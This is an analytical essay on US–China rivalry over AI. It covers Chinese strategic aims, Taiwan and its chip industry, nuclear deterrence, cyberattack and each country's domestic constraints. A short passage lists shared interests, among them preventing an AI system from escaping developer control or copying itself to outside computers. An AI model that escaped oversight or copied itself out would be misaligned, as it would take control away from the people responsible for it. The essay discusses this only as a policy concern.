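Rush Doshi, who later helped shape President Biden's China policy, argued in *The Long Game* (2021) that China has a long-standing strategy to displace American order. Drawing on Communist Party documents, he wrote that China first worked quietly to weaken American influence, then built up its own influence in Asia after the 2008 financial crisis, and began to expand worldwide from about 2016. Others read the Party's texts similarly. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* finds global ambitions in Xi's reports to Party congresses. The Scholar's Stage's *The World That China Wants (III)* quotes an account in which Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping both aimed to catch up with and overtake the most advanced countries.

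Kang, Wong and Chan tested this view with computer-assisted text analysis. They used about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches, drawing on the *People's Daily*, the Party magazine *Qiushi*, and addresses by Xi and other senior officials. They followed three expressions over time: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". In a shorter article, *What China Doesn’t Want* (2025), they reported some of the results:

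- The phrase about the rising East and declining West had appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles.
- Cooperation was the dominant theme in the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States.
- A close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers found no wish for China to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

They concluded that China is a status quo power whose leaders care more about stability at home than about expansion.

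Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that these data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had conceded that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but they argued that China must at least want its own people to believe the message, because it teaches it in primary schools. Gruffydd-Jones answers that the leaders may still believe something else. Pekingnology defends the article, arguing that a government suffers politically if it visibly contradicts what it has taught 1.4 billion people. A reader of the post replied that rising powers rarely announce that they want to dominate. Imperial Japan, for example, spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would counter Western imperialism.

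The less likely an ambitious China would be to publish these texts, the more strongly they support the view that its aims are limited. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that limited and far-reaching aims are equally likely, and that a China with limited aims would have a 95% chance of publishing texts like these. If an ambitious China would have an 80% chance of doing so, the texts should raise the reader's confidence in limited aims only from 50% to 54%. If the political damage from contradicting its schoolbooks cut that 80% to 40%, confidence should rise to 70%.

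Counting mentions of the United States also misses much of Beijing's hostility because, as Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out in *Correspondence*, Beijing usually attacks the country through euphemisms. In its national security white paper of May 2025, for instance, China accuses "some countries" of waging trade and technology wars against it. Similarly, a low count for one phrase doesn't show that the idea behind it is rare. According to China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, use of Xi's phrase "great changes unseen in a century" rose sharply after December 2017, and many Chinese sources link it to the idea of a rising East and a declining West. The journal found no open source that quotes Xi directly and unambiguously using the East–West phrase itself, but Kang and colleagues say he used it in an internal speech in 2023.

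Critics of the article also need to say what evidence would persuade them that China does not seek dominance. Minran Liu, a lecturer at the University of Queensland, raises this question in *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations. If they treat China's military build-up, its anger at American deployments and its fear of containment all as signs of ambition, almost nothing could count against their view. Roy does point to conduct that is harder to explain by fear alone, including Beijing's efforts to break up American alliances and its plan to lead the world in emerging technologies, though a state that feels surrounded might do both.

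The evidence fits a partly revisionist China better than a status quo power or one seeking to replace the United States. China Books Review (2026) reports that Chinese thinkers expect a long period of disorder and mostly debate how China can survive it. They do not want to preserve the status quo, but they do not want China to replace the United States as a global policeman. In *What Does China Want?* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune), Michael Mandelbaum doubts that China would gain much from taking over America's role. A state like this wants a higher rank and more freedom to act, and those aims clash with American primacy even if it does not seek to control the United States.

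### Two political systems

The Chinese government treats national security and the security of Communist Party rule as the same thing. In the 2025 white paper, it called the Party's authority and rule, or "political security", the core of national security. *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026) traces much of Beijing's foreign policy to this concern. It quotes the Chinese strategist Wang Jisi, who says Chinese elites believe Washington has more tools to influence China than it had to influence the Soviet Union. In Scobell and He's account, the leadership feels secure for now but worries about the medium and long term, which helps explain its many multi-year plans for technology and the armed forces.

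American ideals challenge the Chinese Communist Party's right to rule more directly than Chinese ideals challenge American democracy. American presidents have often presented democracy as a model for everyone, while Chinese leaders, as Mandelbaum notes, insist that each country may choose its own form of government. Still, a government that mainly fears trouble at home can behave aggressively abroad. Roy argues that Mao entered the Korean War in 1950 partly because he feared political pressure on his new regime from an American ally on the border. During the Covid-19 pandemic, China punished Australia economically for requesting an investigation into the origins of the virus.

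American restraint might not remove the Party's fear. In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, and Mike Gallagher, a former congressman, quote a passage from Doshi's book saying that China kept seeing an existential threat even while American policy was "largely benign and welcoming". They take this as evidence that harsh American language did not cause the hostility. But supporters of the welcoming policy often said that trade would make China more liberal, and a Party determined to keep its monopoly on power could reasonably see that hope as a threat. Even if Washington promised not to undermine the Party, the United States would still be a prosperous democracy that some Chinese people admire, so part of this clash would remain under any agreement.

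Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat, argued much more broadly in *Has China Won?* (2020) that the two countries' basic national interests do not contradict each other, because both consist in improving their people's lives. Emmie Hine, who studies AI governance at Yale, says something similar about AI in the Australian Institute of International Affairs article. But she notes that China claims to serve all humanity while subjecting Uighurs in Xinjiang to AI-enabled surveillance and detention, and that the American definition of "the people" changes between administrations.

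Mahbubani is right that neither population needs the other to be poor. But almost any two rivals share an interest in prosperity if we describe their interests broadly enough. Governments also have interests that their people may not share, such as the Party's hold on power and perhaps American leaders' wish to stay first. His claim is therefore a better argument that peaceful coexistence is possible than that the present governments want the terms it would require.

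### AI and the spread of values

Many Americans believe that freedom's survival depends on who wins in AI. Panickssery collects several examples in *China Derangement Syndrome*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first". Senator Ted Cruz expects AI to reflect the values of the nation that wins. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about repression in particular, because autocrats today rely on people who sometimes refuse to carry out orders, and AI might not refuse.

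Drexel argues in *Promethean Rivalry* that AI will change how wars are fought, how states govern and how scientists alter human genes, and that the two leading countries will have the most influence over the rules. China already builds surveillance systems for a large market at home and increasingly sells them abroad. Drexel thinks China is unlikely to agree to substantial limits, and that if an uncooperative China nearly matched the United States, the result would probably be a race to the bottom in standards. He therefore wants the United States to seek decisive technical superiority.

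Some of Drexel's own evidence weakens the case that a country's lead spreads its values. He writes that American companies abroad often accommodate or even support authoritarian uses of technology. A foreign government can buy surveillance tools from either country, or limit what it buys to protect its citizens' privacy. Leadership still brings influence, since suppliers choose the default settings and help write the rules. But for China's reaching AGI first to end liberty, its lead would have to be so large that other countries no longer had a choice.

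### Three American fears

Panickssery observes that warnings about a Chinese victory mix several threats: China might rule the United States, it might gain more influence in the rest of the world, or its government might become immune to outside pressure. Supporting each claim takes different evidence, and a policy that guards against one threat may do little about the others.

Chinese rule over the United States would violate the most vital American interest, but evidence that Beijing wants it is very thin. Panickssery notes that China has one foreign military base and one mutual-defence treaty, while the United States has over 700 bases and a large network of alliances. China spends 1.7% of its GDP on its military, and the United States 3.4%. He overstates China's restraint when he writes that it has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, because under Mao it armed communist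 insurgents in Southeast Asia. He also concedes that past restraint may reflect past weakness. A European in 1895 might have dismissed the United States as a distant country with almost no army, but three years later it took most of what remained of Spain's empire.

One of Panickssery's readers thinks that China would obviously take over the world if it alone had superintelligence and would lose almost nothing by doing so. That argument depends far more on the power of the technology than on anything particular to China, and a Chinese strategist could apply it to the United States. The fear of Chinese rule is therefore only as well founded as the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

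Greater Chinese influence would create a real conflict of interest, because both governments want other countries to buy their technology and support them in international bodies. The conflict is not over survival, since American democracy outlasted a period when communist governments ruled about a third of humanity. The two countries can also share influence, as when a third country uses both American cloud services and Chinese open-weight models.

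The two sides' stakes are most unequal over whether China's government becomes immune to outside pressure. The Party regards protection from foreign interference as vital. The United States loses something vital only if it needs to be able to coerce or topple the Chinese government. Some Americans do want to keep that option, and Amodei comes close to saying so when he warns about regimes that AI would make extremely difficult to overthrow. The Chinese people would have the most to lose from a permanently secure dictatorship, which is a serious moral reason for concern but is separate from American safety.

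Some kinds of immunity would endanger Americans, however. An AI system that protects Chinese power stations from hackers makes China safer without making American cities less safe. A system that could find and destroy American nuclear submarines would also protect China, but by removing the threat of retaliation that keeps the United States safe. An agreement would have to distinguish between these kinds of protection, which is hard when similar AI research could contribute to both.

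### Containment and overthrow as seen from Beijing

Chinese fears have a similar structure. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University, which Scobell and He cite, 87.5% of Chinese respondents said the United States aimed to contain China's development. Almost half thought it was trying to subvert China's political system through "peaceful evolution", the Party's term for gradual change encouraged from outside. Around 80% nonetheless had neutral or positive views of American citizens. People in China may answer political surveys cautiously, but these results match what the leadership says.

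China's fear of containment is partly accurate. If the United States must keep unchallenged dominance in technology, China has to stay behind, and restrictions on advanced chips help keep it there. The broader belief that Washington opposes all Chinese development has less support. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, as part of a deal in which China eased its restrictions on rare earths (metals that manufacturers need for electronics and magnets). Scobell and He fault American analysts for inferring China's aims from its capabilities, and note that Beijing also infers American aims from American power, which can lead it to exaggerate American hostility.

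Containment affects an interest that Beijing calls vital, because the Party justifies its rule partly by economic growth. But how serious the clash is depends on how broad the controls are. Limits on chips for military use threaten Chinese growth much less than an effort to hold back the whole economy would.

If the United States used AI to overthrow the Party, American and Chinese vital interests might well collide, at least as the Party defines China's. The United States might use AI to break the censorship system, disable the security services or make China's nuclear weapons useless. Panickssery attributes the idea that an American lead would create interest in overthrowing the Chinese government to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about fast AI progress. The scenario is not American policy, and neither of the American aims quoted above, winning the race and keeping technological dominance,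 requires a new government in Beijing. Yet Chinese leaders cannot verify what a future president would do with such a lead.

Evidence of intent is thus weakest for the most harmful outcomes, Chinese rule over the United States and American overthrow of the Chinese Communist Party. It is much stronger for the American wish to stay ahead in AI and the Chinese refusal to stay behind. These two aims conflict, but mainly over which country leads. Each government's survival is at stake only if a lead in AI would let one country bring about the worst outcome for the other without losing much itself.

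### Shared and relative economic gains

Kang, Wong and Chan write in *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (Pearls and Irritations) that the main disputes between the two countries are economic, commercial and diplomatic. These disputes are less dangerous than a struggle for survival, but just as real. *The Perils of Estrangement*, Asia Society's presentation of an article by Jessica Chen Weiss and James Steinberg, includes Chinese economic policies that harm American workers and companies among the genuine difficulties in the relationship.

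Some gains from AI help both countries, while others consist in being ahead of the rival.

| Gain from AI | Shared or relative | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines and scientific results | Mostly shared | People in both countries can use them, though the inventor may profit first |
| Cheaper software and services | Mostly shared | Buyers gain wherever the seller is based, though rival sellers may lose |
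| Economic growth | Both | Incomes can rise in both countries while one gains strength relative to the other |
| Market share | Relative | One company's larger share leaves a smaller share for others, even if total sales grow |
| Technical standards | Both | Everyone gains from systems that work together, but each country wants its own companies' designs to become the standard |
| Other countries' dependence | Relative | The supplier gains the power to threaten to cut them off |

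Growth is the hardest case because the same increase in wealth can look like a shared gain or a relative loss. If one economy is worth 30 and the other 20, and AI raises them by 20% and 30%, they grow to 36 and 26. Both countries are richer, but the smaller economy has gone from 67% to 72% of the larger one's size. A government that cares about living standards should welcome this result. One that expects its rival to turn wealth into weapons might prefer slower growth for both, so fear about security can cause a dispute over growth that makes both countries richer.

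Trade is also a security issue because each country depends on the other for key supplies. Hine reports that China mines roughly 70% of the world's rare earths and processes 90%, while Nvidia has 92% of the market for the graphics processors that developers use to train AI. Each country can therefore hurt the other by restricting supplies, and both are trying to become less dependent. Mutual dependence favours compromise when both sides want to avoid losses, as in the H20 deal. But each side also has a reason to reduce its own dependence first, because it could then restrict the other's supplies with less risk to its own.

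Economic pressure can also fail when it threatens the Party's standing at home. The United States imposed 125% tariffs on China in April 2025, expecting the threat of economic pain to force concessions. Beijing responded with its own tariffs and restrictions on rare earths, and the two sides agreed to a truce in October. Scobell and He argue that Chinese leaders could not give in quickly because they would have looked weak to their own public. The trade dispute, in which both sides could gain from a deal, had become partly a test of whether the Party would submit to foreign pressure.

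According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what "winning" would look like. A government can tell when it has reached a specific target, such as a reliable supply of chips, but not when it has the largest possible lead, which is what Qian thinks Washington wants.

### Interests in common

The two governments also share interests that do not depend on trust or friendship:

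- **Human control of AI.** Neither gains if an AI system escapes control and acts against its own developers.
- **Human control of nuclear weapons.** In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use them.
- **Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and criminals.** Both countries have cities and computer networks that such groups could attack.
- **Avoiding accidental war.** Neither wants a faulty warning or an autonomous weapon to start a fight that its leaders did not choose.
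- **Economic stability.** Both would lose from a sudden end to trade in chips, minerals and ordinary goods.

The Chinese Communist Party's preoccupation with its own survival makes agreement with Washington harder on other issues, but it should make agreement on human control of AI easier. A government that tolerates no rival source of power has good reason to fear an AI system it cannot control. The Party may also want AI to obey it so completely that citizens cannot resist, so "human control" can mean very different things in Beijing and Washington. The two governments could agree on measures that keep an AI system from copying itself to outside computers without agreeing on whom it should serve.

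Drexel accepts that some dangers cross borders. He cites NotPetya, malware that spread out of control in 2017 and eventually harmed Russia, where it came from. Yet he considers China's weak safety culture the greatest source of catastrophic risk, and he thinks outcompeting Chinese AI may reduce the danger more than limited agreements would. He still recommends continued diplomacy on AI in nuclear command systems and, more discreetly, on AI safety. If he is right about China's safety culture, pressure to catch up could make Chinese developers more careless, and a loss of control in China could harm Americans too. The United States therefore has an interest in making Chinese AI safe, even while trying to stay ahead of China.

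## Whether the lack of a territorial dispute makes war unlikely

Many people who accept that the United States and China are rivals still doubt that they would fight, because neither wants the other's land. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Wars between states are mostly about territory.
2. The United States and China claim none of each other's land.
3. An ocean and nuclear weapons make it almost impossible for either to conquer the other.
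4. Progress in AI gives neither a reason to seize the other's land.
5. The rivalry over AI should therefore not end in war.

If this is right, it holds even if the two governments want incompatible things.

### Territory as a cause of war

Territory is the issue most often behind wars, though estimates of how often vary widely. Since 1945, 85% of fatal militarised conflicts between states have involved territory, according to a review by Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans cited in War on the Rocks. A policy memo from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government attributes between one quarter and three quarters of all wars to territorial disputes, depending on how researchers measure them.

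These shares alone don't show that territorial disputes are especially dangerous, because territory might be what states argue about most. If half of all disputes were about territory and 85% of the fatal ones were, a territorial dispute would be almost six times as likely as any other to turn fatal. If 85% of all disputes were about territory, a territorial dispute would be no more likely than any other to turn fatal.

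In *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992*, Vasquez and Henehan (2001) sorted militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another, by whether a state wanted to change a border, a policy or a regime. Territorial disputes were the most likely to end in war. Policy disputes ended in war less often than chance would predict.

A quarrel over chip exports is a policy dispute, so this finding supports the argument that war is unlikely without a territorial dispute. After 1945, however, disputes over regimes escalated to war more often than chance would predict. If Beijing became convinced that Washington meant to use AI to overthrow the Communist Party, the quarrel would also become a dispute over China's regime.

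*The Steps to War* (Senese and Vasquez, 2008) used disputes from 1816 to 2001 to test whether territory looks dangerous only because neighbours have most of the border disputes and can easily reach each other. According to Slantchev's review, the book found that a common border made a militarised dispute more likely to begin but less likely to become a war. It also found that territorial claims made war more likely, and that the increase was larger for states without a common border, which suggests that distance gives little protection to states that dispute territory.

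Slantchev, a political scientist, doubts that the book establishes what causes what. A leader who already wants a war may use a territorial claim as a pretext, and one who expects a war may make a claim to win support at home. If hostility produces claims, the absence of a claim between Washington and Beijing shows only that their hostility has been limited so far. He also complains that the theory leaves out who decides to start fighting and why.

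The evidence is weaker for the nuclear age. In *Assessing the Steps to War*, Senese and Vasquez (2005) tested whether war becomes more likely as states with a territorial dispute also form alliances, clash repeatedly and arm against each other. The data fully supported this for 1816–1945 but only partly for 1946–92. In the later period, pairs of states that had clashed many times began to ritualise their behaviour and stop short of war.

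Newer territorial claims have also led to deaths less often. Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay, in *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001*, identified 843 claims in which a government officially demanded a specific piece of another state's territory. Fatal fighting broke out over 33% of the claims in the era of the two world wars, compared with six (13%) of the 45 claims made between 1990 and 2001, though these had had little time to turn violent. Asia was less settled than other regions, accounting for nearly half of all the claims still open in 2001.

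Rivals with no territorial dispute do sometimes fight each other. In a study of rivalries from 1816 to 1986, mainly between major states, Vasquez (1996) found that rivals that dispute territory tend to fight each other directly, while those without a territorial dispute tend to go to war only when a third party's war draws them in.

The one war between the United States and the People's Republic of China fits the second path. In 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, the United States defended the South, and China entered the war as American troops approached its border. The two countries fought for more than two years, though neither wanted the other's land and an ocean lay between them. The research on territory therefore supports only the narrower claim that the United States and China are unlikely to fight unless they become involved in someone else's dispute.

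### Distance and nuclear deterrence

Charles Glaser, who had given the spiral model its rational foundation, argued in "Will China's Rise Lead to War?", a 2011 article in Foreign Affairs, that the security dilemma between the United States and China should be mild. He reasoned that each country can protect its vital interests without posing a large threat to the other. The Pacific makes a full-scale invasion of either country virtually impossible. Each can also keep enough nuclear weapons safe from attack to destroy an aggressor's cities, even if the other becomes much richer.

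Deterrence requires very few surviving weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in January 2025. Suppose only half of them could reach the United States, and an American surprise attack destroyed 95% of those. Fifteen warheads would be left, and no American president could gain from a war that destroyed fifteen American cities.

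In Jervis's terms, the United States and China can both defend their homelands easily, so neither has to treat the other's growth as a mortal danger. This is a good reason to reject the idea that rising and established powers must fight. The reason would no longer hold if AI could find and destroy the weapons meant for retaliation, but analysts dispute whether it could.

The Pacific protects each country's own territory, but it doesn't keep their forces apart, and American and Chinese warships regularly pass within sight of each other. The United States has large bases in Japan and South Korea, and its navy patrols close to the Chinese coast, while China has nothing comparable near California. Geography therefore reassures Americans more than it reassures the Chinese.

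Nuclear deterrence may also limit a war over a serious territorial dispute without preventing it. Both sides had nuclear weapons when China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969 and when India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999. Each side can reason that the other will not risk destruction over a small piece of land, and may then feel free to fight for it. Both conflicts were over territory, so they are consistent with the statistics.

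Glaser saw that his optimism depended on places outside the US and Chinese homelands. He wrote that Washington's challenge would be to adjust its policy where less-than-vital interests could cause trouble, with Taiwan as his main example.

### Taiwan

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, though the People's Republic has never governed it. Japan ruled the island from 1895 to 1945. In 1949 the losing side in China's civil war retreated there, and Taiwan has since become a democracy of about 23 million people with its own army and currency. Beijing says it would prefer to unify with Taiwan peacefully, but its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are completely exhausted.

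The American position on Taiwan is deliberately unclear. Washington recognises the government in Beijing and "acknowledges" its view that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for the sale of defensive weapons to Taiwan and requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist an attack on the island, but doesn't commit American forces to fight. This policy of strategic ambiguity is meant to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and his aides said each time that the policy had not changed.

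The United States and China could fight over territory even though neither claims the other's land. An attack on Taiwan would be a war over territory that could draw in the United States, as the invasion of South Korea did. Purely bilateral statistics don't capture this danger because they would record no territorial claim between Washington and Beijing.

Taiwan also has most of the features that make a claim dangerous. Frederick and colleagues list six that make land more valuable to the states that claim it: natural resources, a strategic location, a population, homeland status, ties of identity and a recent history of rule. Taiwan clearly has all of these except perhaps natural resources. Vasquez (2009) summarizes earlier research in *Major Findings on the Steps to War* and reports that claims involving ethnic questions are the most likely to lead to threats or force, followed by claims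 to strategic territory and then claims to economic resources.

The status quo is a kind of bargain in which Taiwan governs itself without formal independence and Beijing tolerates this without giving up its claim. A more explicit division of sovereignty over the island is hard to imagine. The bargain has lasted for decades, and Chinese military flights near the island may have become the kind of ritual that Senese and Vasquez describe. But regular exercises also make preparations for a real attack harder to notice.

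In 2015 Glaser proposed a bargain in the journal International Security. The United States would end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and officially accept a long-term American military role in East Asia. The proposal makes sense if China's aims are limited, because it removes the most likely cause of war. If China's aims are broader, the United States would be giving up a democracy and a strategic position for promises that Beijing could later break. American allies might also wonder whether Washington would abandon them next.

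### Whether Taiwan's chips deter an attack

The rivalry over AI has made Taiwan more important to both sides because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of global capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2022 and expected its share to fall to 47% by 2032. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, produces nearly all the leading AI chips that American companies design. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, but it still starts its newest processes in Taiwan.

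Some Taiwanese officials and commentators call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". They think it deters China because a war would cut off chips that China's economy needs and because the United States would fight to protect its own supply. Others think the chips make war more likely by making the island more valuable. Rendall and colleagues take the more pessimistic view and warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

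A simple calculation shows how the two effects interact. Suppose that Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100 and the status quo at 0. Without American intervention, an attack has an 80% chance of success and China's losses are 40, so the attack's expected value is 40. With intervention, the chance of success falls to 30% and the losses rise to 70, so the expected value is −40. Beijing then expects to gain from attacking only if it thinks the chance of American intervention is below 50%.

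Now suppose that war would also cut off China's supply of Taiwanese chips, a loss of 15. An attack is then worth 25 without intervention and −55 with it, so Beijing expects to gain only if it puts the chance of intervention below about 31%. The shield works in this example, but only if China can buy the chips in peacetime. American export controls have ended China's legal access to the best of them, which has probably removed part of the loss that was supposed to deter an attack. Some of that loss remains, because China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan.

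If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to build superintelligence with Taiwanese chips, they might even see the destruction of Taiwan's chip factories as a gain rather than a loss. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, so destroying the factories would slow the growth of the American lead without erasing it. The war might also ruin China's own trade and perhaps bring down its government.

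Capturing the factories intact is a less plausible motive. Chip plants depend on a constant supply of foreign machines, chemicals and software, and on engineers who might flee or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate.

The chips probably affect American decisions more than Chinese ones. Beijing had claimed Taiwan for nearly four decades when TSMC was founded in 1987, and it would presumably still claim it if every chip factory moved to Arizona. For Washington, the chips make Taiwan, which Glaser called a less-than-vital interest, closer to a vital one. This should make American intervention more credible, which helps deterrence, but it also makes his bargain much harder to accept and a war more likely to spread if deterrence fails. These effects should weaken as production moves to the United States.

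### Disputes that involve American allies

China also has maritime disputes with two countries that the United States has promised by treaty to defend.

| Dispute | What is at stake | American position |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Self-government for 23 million people, a strategic island and most advanced chip production | No defence treaty since 1980, and no clear answer on whether it would fight |
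| South China Sea, with the Philippines and others | Reefs, fishing grounds, shipping lanes, and oil and gas | The treaty with the Philippines covers armed attacks on its forces, public vessels and aircraft there |
| Senkaku Islands, with Japan (China calls them the Diaoyu) | Uninhabited islands and the waters around them | No view on who owns the islands, but the treaty with Japan covers them |

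The United States has made its firmest defense promises over the least valuable territory. That makes deliberate war over a reef unlikely, but an accidental clash could force the United States to choose between fighting and breaking its promise. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards armed with knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The Philippine government decided not to treat the incident as an armed attack, so it did not invoke its mutual defense treaty with the United States. That decision would have been harder if a sailor had died.

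### Cyberattack and the protection of distance

The Pacific protects the United States less well against cyberattack than against invasion, because distance does not slow a cyberattack down. In February 2024, American agencies warned that a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. AI can make such attacks easier by finding and exploiting software flaws faster.

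The usual reply is that hackers can't occupy a city, and a country under cyberattack can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. This is convincing for the largest attacks, since a government trying to conquer or destroy the United States by cyberattack would have to expect a nuclear response. It is less convincing for smaller ones, because a threat to answer a blackout with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. Nuclear deterrence therefore leaves open the kind of attack that would be most useful in a war over Taiwan, one that delays American forces for a few weeks without killing many people.

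Cyberattacks could also interfere with deterrence. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could pose new threats to command and control, the systems that leaders use to detect an attack and give orders to their forces. If a Chinese early-warning system failed during a crisis, its operators might not know whether the cause was a fault, an ordinary intrusion or the start of an American attack, and automated weapons would leave them less time to find out.

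Weaker nuclear powers that are losing ground might then be tempted to automate the decision to launch. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for retaliating if its leaders had been killed. Biden and Xi's agreement that people should control nuclear weapons rules this out in principle, but neither country can easily inspect the other's launch systems. All this makes a crisis more dangerous but doesn't make conquest easier. It therefore weakens the conclusion that war is unlikely more than the claim that distance and nuclear weapons protect both homelands.

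### Attack without conquest

AI gives neither country much reason to take the other's land. An invader would gain little from seizing a data centre whose owners could erase the models in it, and thieves can copy a model's weights without crossing a border. A country's strength in AI comes mostly from its researchers, companies and access to chips, none of which an army can easily capture in working order.

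But states also go to the brink of war over what a rival might do to them. In 1962 the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, though it had no territorial dispute with the Soviet Union and no wish to conquer it. Rendall and colleagues mention this crisis when they consider whether a government might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it gaining a decisive lead. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if it could see that the rival was about to win permanent dominance.

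Neither the United States nor China is likely to start a war to take the other's land, and a quarrel over AI policy would be an unusual reason to fight. But this does not show that war between them is unlikely, because they effectively have a territorial dispute over Taiwan. Their rivalry over AI has made Taiwan more valuable to the United States and weakened one of China's reasons to leave it alone.

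## Whether problems at home hold the two states back

China's economy has slowed and its population is ageing, while Americans are arguing over data centres and who should pay for the electricity they use. An optimist might conclude that both governments are too busy with problems at home to risk a confrontation over AI, since neither could withstand one or would gain from it.

Problems at home discourage a state from going to war only if fighting would make them worse or harder to bear, so listing them is not enough to support this conclusion. A shortage of money, for example, leaves a government worse off whether it fights or not. A limit on AI development may also be irrelevant to war. If China can't get enough chips, it will train smaller models, but it can still use its warships as before.

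| Limit | Effect on AI development | Effect on the cost of war |
|---|---|---|
| China: scarce advanced chips | Slows it | Small, because most weapons can use older chips |
| China: ageing population | Mostly changes priorities, towards automation | Raises it gradually |
| China: weak demand and debt | Mostly changes priorities, towards products that sell | Raises it, because sanctions could stop exports |
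| China: Party control of AI | Delays some public products | None |
| US: electricity supply | Slows new data centres | None |
| US: opposition to data centres | Delays or moves projects | None |
| US: divided politics | Little so far | Unclear |
| US: dependence on private investors | None while money flows, but a sharp slowdown if it stops | Raises it, because a war over Taiwan could crash the market |

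### China's limits

The shortage of advanced chips slows Chinese AI more than anything else. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) points out that China cannot get extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Without them, it can't make advanced chips in large numbers at a reasonable cost. The shortage matters less to the armed forces, because a drone needs far less compute to recognise a target than a company needs to train a frontier model.

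Ageing works more slowly. In *Organizing American Policy Around "Peak China" is a Bad Bet* (2024), Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, cites an estimate that China will have 52 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age in 2050, up from 21 in 2023. Leaving out children, and assuming the same share of working-age people have jobs, each worker would have to produce about 26% more by 2050 to keep output per person steady, or less than 1% more a year. Paying for old age will be harder. *China Is a Declining Power* (Brands and Beckley, 2021) cites projections that medical and social security spending will have to rise from 10% to 30% of GDP by 2050, which would leave much less for the armed forces.

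Debt and weak demand are more immediate problems. According to Hass, China's total debt reached a record 288% of GDP in 2023. The property market, which held about 70% of private wealth, was in a slump, and local governments that had relied on land sales were cutting salaries and services. He put growth at around 5% a year, half the rate of 2009–2012. AI companies therefore need products that earn money soon, as a Chinese expert explained at a meeting that Gregory Kulacki describes in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025). The state can ease some of this pressure on AI by steering household savings towards favoured industries. But China depends on exports because its own consumers buy too little, and the state could not protect exporters from wartime sanctions.

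The Party also wants to control what AI produces. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". But the rules exempt research and any system that companies don't offer to the public in China, so they burden chatbots much more than research labs. Kulacki's Chinese colleague also said that the government was very worried about the social and political disruption AI could cause. This concern may lead the government to restrict some uses, but it hardly changes how much the two states would lose in a war.

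### American limits

American companies have better access to chips but struggle to power them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to speed up permits for power generation at data centres and to protect households from higher bills.

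Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Ferguson. He assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, or $0.8–1.8 trillion a year. The affected projects were worth 9–20% of one year of that spending. This is a substantial obstacle, but some of the projects were only delayed, and companies can often build elsewhere.

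National politics had slowed AI much less by mid-2026. In one poll, 76% of Americans said AI needed regulation, and 60% of Trump voters were worried about its rapid development. Yet Ferguson's list of nine constraints on the AI race that June did not include American regulation. In an order signed the same month, Trump only asked some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. State legislatures, however, were considering about 370 AI measures, nearly a third of them from Republican-led chambers.

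Some American officials fear that these divisions encourage rivals to be more aggressive. To test this, Myrick and Wang (2024), in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, surveyed 2,046 Chinese adults and had half of them read about extreme polarisation in American politics. Reading about it did not make people favour a more assertive Chinese foreign policy or think the United States weaker. Myrick and Wang also compared how eight rival governments, including China's, behaved before and after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Hostility towards the United States rose slightly, mostly as mockery and criticism, for no more than two weeks. The general fear has little support, though neither test can show how a handful of Chinese leaders would behave in a crisis over Taiwan.

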